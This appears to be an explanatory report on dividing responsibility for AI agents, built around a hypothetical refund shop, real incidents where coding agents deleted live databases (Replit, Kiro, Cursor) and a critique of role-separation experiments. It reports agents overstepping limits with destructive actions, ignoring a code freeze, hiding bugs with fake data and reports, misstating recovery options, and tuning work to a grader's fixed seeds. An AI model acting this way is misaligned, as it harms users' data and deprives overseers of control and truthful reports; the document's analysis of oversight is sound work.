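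| Keep the rules correct | Daniel Osei, customer service manager | Can approve, change or suspend any rule | Supplier warnings and staff reports | Two hours a week |
| Test the whole process and stop it if errors exceed the limit | Mina Park, systems engineer | Can switch off the agent without asking | Logs, test results and the developer's documentation | One day a month, plus a rota for urgent faults |
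| Decide claims that the agent refers | Ruth Kaplan, claims lead | Can pay or refuse, whatever the agent recommends | Photo, order, rule and recommendation | 10 minutes a claim, up to 35 a day |
| Approve account closures | Tom Byrne, fraud specialist | Can reject a closure or leave the account open | Original photos, full history and supplier warnings | 30 minutes a case, up to 8 a day |
| Start a task within the permitted uses | Clara Webb, claims clerk | Can narrow, postpone or cancel the task | The number of accounts affected, shown before it runs | Five minutes a task |
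| Explain mistakes and put them right | Aisha Bello, complaints manager | Can reverse any decision and compensate the customer | The complete record, including the approver's reasons | One hour a case, within two working days |

The model developer has no row because Marsh can't assign work to another company. The shop could ask for a contract that requires the developer to report known weaknesses, and Park would read the reports. In a smaller firm, one person might be named in several rows if they have time for all the work. Ideally, the person who handles complaints would not be the one who made the decisions customers complain about.

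The time column is the easiest to test. On the day of the vase case, Byrne received 60 proposed closures, which would have taken him 30 hours to review at 30 minutes each. According to the table, he reviews eight and the other 52 accounts stay open, which may let some fraud continue. Marsh has to accept that risk, hire more people or narrow the search for suspicious accounts. If she tells Byrne to clear all 60 by the evening, she has changed the assignment and should answer for the errors that follow.

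The table also makes it possible to divide the blame for the vases more fairly. If Osei received the supplier's warning and had time to act on it, he answers for leaving the rule unchanged. Park answers if the agent started handling fraud cases without a test that she had the time and authority to require. Byrne answers if he had the original photos and half an hour to check them but never opened them. Bello restores the £300 without waiting for the others to settle who was at fault.

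None of the studies tested whether a table like this reduces mistakes. Its value depends on what happens when somebody lacks the resources listed in a row. If Byrne no longer has the photos or the time, he should be able to report that in writing. The duty should then return to Marsh until she supplies them or suspends the closures.

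## Tracing a failure to the role that caused it

The refund shop's records should show whether Osei, Park or Byrne is responsible for the closed account. Working through the records in a fixed order helps keep the investigation from ending at the agent's mistake.

### Six questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Record that answers it | Who may have something to fix |
|---|---|---|
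| Did a standard cover the case? | The rules in force at that moment | Whoever sets the standards |
| Could the executor see it? | The full text the model received before it acted | Whoever runs the harness |
| Did anything enforce it, or was it only text? | The list of automatic checks and their results | Whoever chose how to enforce it |
| Did the permissions allow the action anyway? | The account the agent used and its access rights at the time | Whoever grants access |
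| Did a person approve it, and with what information? | The approver's name, the time and a copy of the screen | The approver, or whoever designed the screen |
| Had anyone changed the rule? | The history of changes to rules, checks and permissions | Whoever made or approved the change |

Suppose the agent pays a £140 claim supported by a blurred photo, although the limit for photo claims is £100. The rule covered this case and was in the text the model received. The payment program should have rejected the payment, but the agent had recorded the claim as a return, so the limit didn't apply. Nobody approved the payment because confirmed returns don't need approval. The history of changes shows that the program used to require a warehouse record for every return. Park had switched that check off a week earlier, while the warehouse system was down, and forgot to switch it on again.

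An investigator who stopped after finding the agent's mistake would probably have reworded the rule. The shop should find out how often the agent mislabels claims, but restoring the check would stop the payment even when the agent mislabels one. An investigator therefore has good reason to ask all six questions, even after one of them has revealed a fault.

The records have to capture how things stood when the failure happened, since someone may have corrected the rule afterwards. They also need to show which rules reached the model, because a copy of the rule store may include rules that never did. For approvals, they need a copy of the screen to prove that Byrne saw a summary instead of the photos, since a name and a time would prove only that he clicked the button.

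The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. When asked why it acted, a language model writes a plausible answer based on the text it has at that point, and that answer may not match what led to the action.

### A code freeze at Replit

Replit sells a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried it and posted daily reports. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on 17 July that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. He then reported that it had deleted the project's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

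SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

| Question | Answer for the deletion at Replit |
|---|---|
| Did a standard cover the case? | Yes, the freeze, and an instruction to show proposed changes first |
| Could the agent see it? | Probably, since Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capitals |
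| Did anything enforce it? | No |
| Did the permissions allow the action? | Yes, because test data and live data shared one database |
| Did a person approve it? | No, according to Lemkin |
| Had anyone changed the rule? | There is no report of a change |

We can say only that the agent could probably see the instruction, because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding the instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent could evidently refer to the instruction by then, but the screenshots don't show whether it was in the model's context when the agent ran the command.

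Lemkin and Replit shared the builder's job. Lemkin wrote the freeze, but Replit controlled the permissions and the harness, and SaaStr maintains that users had no way to enforce a freeze on the platform. Lemkin could still have checked how the platform stored his data. SaaStr partly concedes this, saying it never occurred to the team that the two databases would be the same one. The Stack criticises Lemkin more harshly, for believing the agent about recovery when Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature.

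Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced several fixes. Most importantly, the company began separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to test databases by default. This change in permissions would have protected the live data even if the agent ignored every instruction. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation, which added to the knowledge in the agent's standards. Masad said the agent had lacked the right documents, which explains its bad advice about recovery better than it explains the deletion.

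A third repair was a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. It makes supervision easier, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces a code freeze. Once the user leaves that mode, the agent may again be able to ignore a freeze.

Replit automatically creates a separate live database when a user publishes an app on its current infrastructure, according to its current documentation, but users with an older type of test database have to switch the option on themselves. The separation protects those users only if they notice the setting.

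### Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and this interrupted the system for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

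Amazon said in a February 2026 rebuttal that the interruption was brief and that no customer had enquired about it. The company said it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work.

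These accounts of the cause conflict less than they seem to. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and the Financial Times also reported that the agent's permissions were broad. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro attempted it. An ordinary script with excessive permissions does only what its author wrote, whereas Kiro reportedly chose the deletion itself, so the permissions error doesn't rule out a bad decision by the agent. An engineer might have made the same choice, so the case doesn't show that agents are more dangerous than people.

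"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but someone else may have set up those permissions. The history of changes to the role would show who did. Without that history, the phrase implies that the engineer was at fault.

The Financial Times reported that such changes would normally need a second person's approval, so a standard existed, but nothing enforced it here. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users can configure which actions it may take. The public accounts don't show whether the engineer approved the deletion or had allowed Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody examined the deletion beforehand.

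AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. If an agent also works through that person's account, the access log may contain only the person's name, and an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent issued a command. The refund agent should therefore have its own account, even if it needs the same access as a member of staff.

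Amazon's main repair was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with staff training. This changed supervision, and it also changed permissions if engineers now need a colleague's agreement to get access. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the incident was simply user error. A company can sensibly respond to one person's mistake by adding a second person, so the repair doesn't disprove that claim, but it suggests that Amazon also saw a gap in its own procedures.

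The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. The Financial Times reported that it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was mostly about which division had the problem.

### An outdated page at Amazon's shop

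Amazon's next public dispute came in March 2026, when the company responded to reports that AI had contributed to several outages of its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Here the engineer was the executor and the AI was an adviser. The AI had access to a written source that covered the case, but the source was wrong, so the fault lay first with whoever should have updated or removed that page. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, which is a weakness in the technical limits. The fix it described was updating the guidance, which is a change to the standards. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

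Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which the advice came through an AI tool, though an engineer who read the old page directly might have made the same mistake. The company's internal records are also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that CNBC found that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the product, and outsiders can't tell which.

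The refund shop can avoid this uncertainty by saving every version of an incident report with its editor's name. People whose decisions are under investigation should be able to add comments but not remove earlier text. NIST's rule that those who control access should not also control the audit serves the same purpose.

### More deletions in 2026

Agents continued to destroy live data after Replit's repairs. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, along with the backups stored with it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting provider. The agent later listed the safety rules it had broken, so at least some rules were written down, but the permissions still allowed the deletion.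 Crane blamed the vendors, but many people online blamed him, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions, and Replit's fix from the previous year would have addressed the confusion between live and test databases. But the partial recovery was a separate failure. Better permissions might have prevented the deletion, while a tested backup would have limited the harm from any deletion, including one by a person.

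Permissions can also cover more than they appear to. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. An agent with permission to clear one folder may follow such a link and delete files outside it. A record of the agent's access rights then has to include the places those rights actually reached.

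### The missing season of a Swedish television show

All six questions assume that an agent did the damage. In a Swedish case from October 2026, that is the main point in dispute.

The broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the first season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before it was due to air. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, where unnamed sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it did not know of any AI involvement.

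By the next day, TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere moved to 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports that TV4 denied AI was to blame.

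On its own, "the human factor" could describe a person who gave an agent too much access, but TV4 also denied that AI was the cause. The broadcaster commissioned the show and has an interest in how people see the loss, but the competing story comes from unnamed sources. The server's access log could settle the matter by showing which account deleted the files, if any agent had its own account.

Even if no one finds out whether a person or an agent gave the command, two weaknesses need attention. Some account could delete the only finished copy of the season, and the backup didn't work. The new edit replaces the lost work, but it doesn't change the standards, permissions or supervision that allowed the loss.

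### What incident reports leave out

Incidents become news because they are dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases, none involving an attacker. If those cases came from 188,000 jobs, the failure rate would be one in 1,000, and if they came from 188 million, it would be one in a million. Nobody knows the number of jobs or how many failures companies kept to themselves. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of damage.

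The selection of published incidents probably also distorts the picture of what causes failures, and may make permissions look like a more common cause than bad standards. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and deleting one usually takes broad permissions. An outdated rule that leads an agent to refuse one valid refund in 50 could go unnoticed for a year, and would get little press coverage if anyone found it.

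Most accounts also come from people with something at stake. Replit and Amazon sell these agents. Lemkin and Crane had reason to emphasise the vendors' faults over their own, and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous. Later retellings add little independent evidence. The reports on Kiro in The Decoder, GeekWire and The Standard all start from the same Financial Times article. They also differ on details such as timing, as The Standard dates both outages to December, while The Decoder places them "in recent months".

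Incident databases can add their own errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed the tool to make changes. AI generated at least the summaries of both entries. Anyone who counts causes from such a database should first check each case against the original statements.

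The refund shop can analyze its own failures better because it has a record of every claim. Suppose staff check 1,000 random claims and find 12 errors. Using the six questions, they trace seven to outdated rules, three to missing checks and two to hurried approvals. The estimated error rate is then 1.2%, and the shop has reason to start with the rules, even if the only complaint was about a hurried approval.

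## Testing whether separating the roles helps

The refund shop can count errors to find out where its system fails, but not whether the agent would make more errors if it could edit its own rules. Finding that out requires comparing two setups that differ only in whether the roles are separated. Guan and colleagues ran two controlled experiments on the Dual-Helix framework, but neither includes this comparison.

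### Refactoring in five steps without a person

In the first experiment, gpt-5.2 had to restructure an old mapping program of 2,432 lines. It moved the settings into one file, rewrote the map, the charts and the user interface as separate modules, and then wrote the documentation. A script ran the whole conversation, and no person stepped in. Every agent received the same instructions, the same old code and the history of its own conversation. Only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at each step, differed between the three conditions:

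- no guidance
- one fixed prompt with the project's background, facts and rules
- rules that the framework selected for each step, with a running record of earlier decisions

The researchers ran each condition five times and scored the work from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including accessibility, rule compliance and coherence between steps. A program did most of the scoring by searching for particular text, and gpt-5.2 itself judged coherence. Rule compliance and coherence each counted one and a half times as much as the other criteria, and the total was out of 10.

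| Measure | Fixed prompt | Rules supplied step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 10 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Standard deviation (SD), the typical spread between runs | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Rule compliance out of 2 | 1.30 | 1.66 |

Both did better than the agent with no guidance. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two means is not significant and present the smaller spread as the main benefit. They estimate that the worst results rise from about 4.8, where a developer might have to rewrite a module, to about 6.0, where an ordinary review would be enough. These estimates are close to the means minus two SDs, so they are only as reliable as the SDs.

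### Checking the statistics

The reported figures don't fit together. Welch's t-test, which the researchers used, divides the difference between two means by the uncertainty in that difference. With the printed means and SDs, the calculation is:

t = (6.73 − 6.45) / √(0.79²/5 + 0.36²/5) = 0.28 / 0.39 ≈ 0.72

Guan and colleagues report t = 1.60 and p = 0.169, but their other printed figures give t = 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.5. The reported effect size of 0.46 (the difference divided by the typical SD) matches those figures, whereas a t of 1.60 would need an effect size of about 1.0. The difference is not significant either way, but the evidence for it is even weaker with the lower t. The results are in public notebooks, so someone could trace the mistake.

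The researchers report no test of the difference in spread. The ratio of the variances (the squared SDs) is 0.79²/0.36², or about 4.8. With five runs per condition, an F-test, the usual way to compare two variances, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the SDs runs from about 0.7 to 6.8, so the fixed prompt could produce anything from somewhat less spread than the framework to nearly seven times as much. Halving the spread would be valuable, but five runs per condition are too few to establish that the framework does this.

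The agent with step-by-step rules scored 0.36 higher on rule compliance, which adds about 0.39 points to its weighted total out of 10. Its total was only 0.28 points higher, so it must have scored about 0.1 weighted points lower on the other five criteria combined.

Some of the gain may also come from scoring details in the prompts. The scoring program looked for exact page element names and for an event called "scenario-changed", a message with fields for year, level and feet that passes between parts of the refactored program. The published example of a step-by-step prompt gives those names and fields. The published fixed prompt includes an instruction to keep element names unchanged but doesn't list them or mention the event. An agent could have copied the element names from the old code, but it would probably have had to guess the event's name and fields.

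Guan and colleagues say that both agents had exactly the same information. The published fixed prompt is only about 200 words long, but the paper gives its length as 4,000 tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word). The published version may be an excerpt, although its caption calls it the full prompt. If it is complete, the experiment partly measured which agent knew what the scorer would look for.

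The paper also seems to contradict itself about which prompt was longer. The results section gives 4,000 tokens for the fixed prompt and 1,400 for each step-by-step prompt, and uses this to argue that the organisation of the rules mattered more than their quantity. The limitations section says that the step-by-step condition retrieved more tokens. Both could be true if the five shorter prompts contained up to 7,000 tokens between them, but then the agent with step-by-step rules may have received more information overall, which would undermine the argument about organisation.

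### Fifteen maps of COVID-19

In the second experiment, gemini-3.5-flash had to make an interactive map of COVID-19 cases in Miami-Dade County. The rule store was the one a model had built from Mooney and Juhász's 2020 article on pandemic maps. Guan and colleagues compared the full system with an agent that had no rule store and with three versions of the system, each with one kind of content deleted. They ran each condition three times.

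The paper's three authors rated all 15 maps without knowing which condition had produced them. They scored each map from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, including whether it stated its sources and explained its uncertainty.

| Version | Mean score out of 10 | Lowest and highest | Sources and uncertainty, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule store | 6.22 | 3 and 8 | 0.33 |
| Full system | 8.33 | 7 and 10 | 1.33 |
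| Without knowledge | 8.00 | 6 and 9 | 1.11 |
| Without behaviours | 7.22 | 6 and 10 | 1.00 |
| Without skills | 6.33 | 4 and 9 | 0.89 |

A test of all five conditions together gave p = 0.15, so the differences could be due to chance. The researchers point to a large effect size of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with five conditions and only 15 maps, this measure would average about 0.29 even if the conditions made no difference.

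The raters often disagreed. All three gave the same score on 32% of the 75 items. Their scores were within one point of each other on 91%, but three people choosing at random on a three-point scale would achieve this 56% of the time. Blind rating is a strength of the design, but the raters knew the framework's rules and may sometimes have recognised its maps, for example from the maps' notes on data sources.

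The comparison with the unguided agent mostly tests whether advice helps. The rating criteria came from the same article as the rules, while the unguided agent was told only to use its best judgement. Nearly half of the 2.11-point difference came from the criterion on sources and uncertainty. A sixth condition, with the article pasted into an ordinary prompt, would have shown whether the rule store helps more than the article alone.

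Guan and colleagues tentatively conclude that skills contributed most, followed by behaviours and then knowledge. The poor result without skills has another possible explanation. The agent retrieves rules through the skills they govern, so removing the skills may also have stopped it from retrieving some of the rules.

### What neither experiment varied

Neither experiment tested the rules without the role separation. In the refactoring experiment, the agents differed in the text they received, not in whether they could change the rules. In the map experiment, every version with a rule store had the same build phase and the same ban on changing the rules. Even if the framework's gains are real, these experiments can't show how much of them came from separating the roles.

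The map experiment also used one set of rules, which a model built from one article, so it can't show whether a person would have written better rules or how much the results depend on that model's reading of the article.

Xi tested a related separation, between an agent's persona and the work it carries out. The separation held across five models from four providers, and connecting the two sides took less than 0.2% of the running time. These tests showed that the separation worked as designed, but they didn't measure whether it improved the agent's work.

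### Experiments that come closer

The closest test comes from automated program search, in which an agent writes many versions of a program and builds on the best ones. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of directing the search. In one version, separate software chose which earlier program to build on, which lessons to keep in shared notes and when to change direction. In the other, the agent that wrote the programs made these decisions itself. Both versions used the same model, the same limit of 50 attempts and the same hidden scoring program. The two tasks were filtering noise out of signals and fitting 26 circles into a square.

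| Measure | Separate software decides | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Signal filtering, mean score | 0.760 | 0.639 |
| Circle packing, mean score | 2.6340 | 2.6253 |
| Shared notes per run | 4 to 16 | 35 to 45 |
| Tokens per run | 26 to 28 million | about 33 million |

The notes are especially relevant to the builder's role. Agents drafted them in both versions, but in the first, the software decided when to request a note and checked it before other agents could read it. When agents controlled the notes, about 90% came from attempts that had changed the score by less than 2%. The software admitted no such notes. Similar clutter could build up in a rule store if an agent can add to it freely.

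Each version ran only three times per task. The p-value, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, is about 0.05 for signal filtering and 0.35 for circle packing. The separate software also followed a search strategy that its designers had worked out in advance, while the agent had to devise its own. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better strategy rather than from separating the roles, and putting an equally good strategy in the agent's prompt might have narrowed the gap. The result also may not apply when a person reviews the proposals instead of software, since people get tired.

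Ai and colleagues also tested what happens when agents can read the scoring code. Across three systems, access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original signals but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal, where two of the three did worse. One program contained a comment that its settings were tuned to "the grader's fixed seeds", meaning the particular test signals. These results support keeping verifiers where the executor can't read them, at least when the work has to apply to new cases. For circle packing, where the test case is the whole task, access changed the score by less than 1%.

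*EnRealWorld* (2026), about agents that build 3D scenes that change over time, offers some evidence that separating roles prevents context contamination. The full system, which gave each role its own session, scored 53.2 for functional completion, compared with 39.7 for a version that put every role's instructions and tools into a single session. But the full system also had discussions led by a manager agent and limits on what each role could see, so separate sessions may explain only part of the difference.

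Evidence from reviewing is less encouraging. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model finds more errors in a fresh session than in the one where it produced the work. Song (2026) later audited the data from that research in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and excluded a run whose records might not have been the model's own output. Without that run, the F1 scores for fresh sessions (28.6%) and shared sessions (27.1%) did not differ significantly. F1 combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

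Using a different model as the reviewer may help more than using a fresh session of the same model. In Song's data, one review by the original model and one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the improvement may have come from that model being a better reviewer.

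The same problem affects other tests of role separation. In *Dashboard2Code* (2026), Claude's score for reconstructing data dashboards rose from 44.3 to 49.2 when one agent explored the dashboard and another wrote the code, but the divided versions combined two different models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that giving each model its stronger role raised accuracy by up to 44%, and that swapping the two models' roles could lower it by 36%. An experiment that changes both the roles and the models therefore can't isolate the effect of separating the roles.

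### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary who builds the rules and, independently, whether the executor can change them.

| Builder | Separate: the executor can only read the rules | Shared: the executor can also change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The person writes the rules and makes all changes | The person writes the first rules, and the executor may edit them |
| A model | A model writes the rules and makes all changes in its own sessions | A model writes the first rules, and the executor may edit them |

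Each run could start with the five refactoring steps and continue with ten requests for changes to the program, because a bad rule may do little harm in the task that prompted it and cause trouble only later.

Each builder's first set of rules should be the starting point for two runs, one with separate roles and one with shared roles. The experiment needs several people and several model builds, or one unusually good builder could decide the result. Every run should use the same model and the same total token budget, including any tokens the model uses as builder. Equal budgets matter because *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better than teams once both had the same budget for thinking.

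File permissions should enforce the separation, because if the agent were only instructed not to edit the rules, the experiment would also test whether it obeys. *TeamBench* (2026) gives its planner, executor and verifier separate containers, which are closed-off environments with only the files and tools each role needs. Its executor sees a brief instead of the full requirements. In this experiment, however, the executor should be able to read every rule, because otherwise it might do poorly for lack of information.

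The researchers have to lock the verifier in all four conditions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which an agent may edit its harness but can only read the verifier, the records of earlier runs and the model settings. The researchers should also clear the agent's memory between tasks in every condition, because an executor with locked rules could still write itself new ones in its memory. Measurements in *Layered Mutability* (2026) suggest that stored memories can keep changing an agent's behaviour after someone has restored its original instructions.

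They should then check that the permissions divided the authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) scores how far each party can bring about outcomes without anyone else's agreement. In one coding agent, requiring a person's approval lowered the agent's score only from 1.000 to 0.764, because most outcomes didn't need approval. A similarly small change in this experiment would mean that the permissions had barely separated the roles.

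Many organisations let the agent draft rules and a person approve them, as the FutureShorelines team did. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that approval leaves a hazard, because the agent still writes the text that an authorised person adopts. Drafting with approval should therefore be a third level of access. If it were part of the "separate" conditions, nobody could tell whether a bad rule got through because of the agent's draft or the builder's judgement.

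### Four outcomes to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality | Hidden tests of the finished program, and blind ratings by people outside the research team |
| Rule violations | Automatic checks against the starting rules |
| Rule drift | The performance of fresh agents on a fixed set of tasks, first with the starting rules and then with the final ones |
| Human hours | All the time people spend writing rules, approving changes and repairing the work |

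The checks for violations have to use the starting rules because an executor with write access could otherwise comply by relaxing a rule. But some rule changes will be improvements, so independent reviewers should judge each change without knowing who made it, and leave justified departures from the starting rules out of the violation count.

Counting edits is not enough to measure drift. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons an agent writes for itself help with similar tasks but hurt performance on different ones, especially when the lessons are broad. The fixed tasks should therefore include some that are unlike those in the run.

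The researchers could also plant a few bad rules at the start. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted rules such as writing counts in words, which cut an agent's accuracy on counting questions from 90% to zero. The agent ignored another planted rule, so the researchers should first check that each one does damage. Planting rules makes the test fairer to the shared conditions, because an executor that can repair a bad rule at once may do better than one that has to wait for the builder. Skills in Skill∞ improved when agents revised them against test results, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

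The count of human hours has to include preparation time. In Yan's study, setting rules in advance reduced permission requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but it did not reliably reduce the total time people spent when that total included writing the rules.

The experiment's results might still depend on the model. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared rules for when a reviewer may override an agent's decision, using two models and two kinds of task, and no rule was best in every case. The experiment should be repeated with at least one other model before anyone bases general advice on it.

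### How many runs it would take

The Dual-Helix figures give a starting point for the size of the experiment. By convention, researchers aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 threshold. For a difference in means, the number of runs per condition is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.456² ≈ 76

Here 0.456 is the effect size before rounding, 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With five runs per condition, the original experiment had about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

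A difference in spread as large as the reported one is easier to detect. With a variance ratio of 4.8, an approximate formula gives:

n = 1 + (2 × (1.96 + 0.84) / ln 4.8)² ≈ 14

Studying the two questions in one crossed experiment saves some runs, because each comparison of separate and shared access can use runs with both kinds of builder. Finding out whether separation helps more with one kind of builder takes many more runs.

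| What the experiment should detect | Runs in each of the four conditions | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| The reported difference in spread, between any two conditions | 14 | 56 |
| The reported difference in means, averaged over both kinds of builder | 38 | 152 |
| The reported difference in means, between any two conditions | 76 | 304 |
| A difference of the same size between separation's effect with a person and with a model | 151 | 604 |

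These numbers are for independent runs with roughly bell-shaped scores. Runs that share a builder are not fully independent, so the experiment may need more runs. The effect sizes come from five runs per condition with a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Separating roles could also have a smaller or larger effect than a whole framework. A pilot with ten runs per condition would give a better estimate of how much scores vary.

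People's time is likely to be the main limit. If a person spent four hours on each run, the 76 runs with human builders in the 152-run version would take 304 hours. A research team could start with the two model-builder conditions and add human builders if the results justify the time. Those two conditions need 28 runs for the difference in spread or 152 for the difference in means.

The refund shop could try a smaller version on 200 old claims that experienced staff have already decided. It could run the agent on them 14 times with locked rules and 14 times with permission to edit the rules, starting from the same rules each time and paying no refunds. The shop could then compare the wrong decisions under each setup and read the agent's changes to the rules. The results would apply only to the shop's own rules, claims and model, which are the ones it has to decide about.
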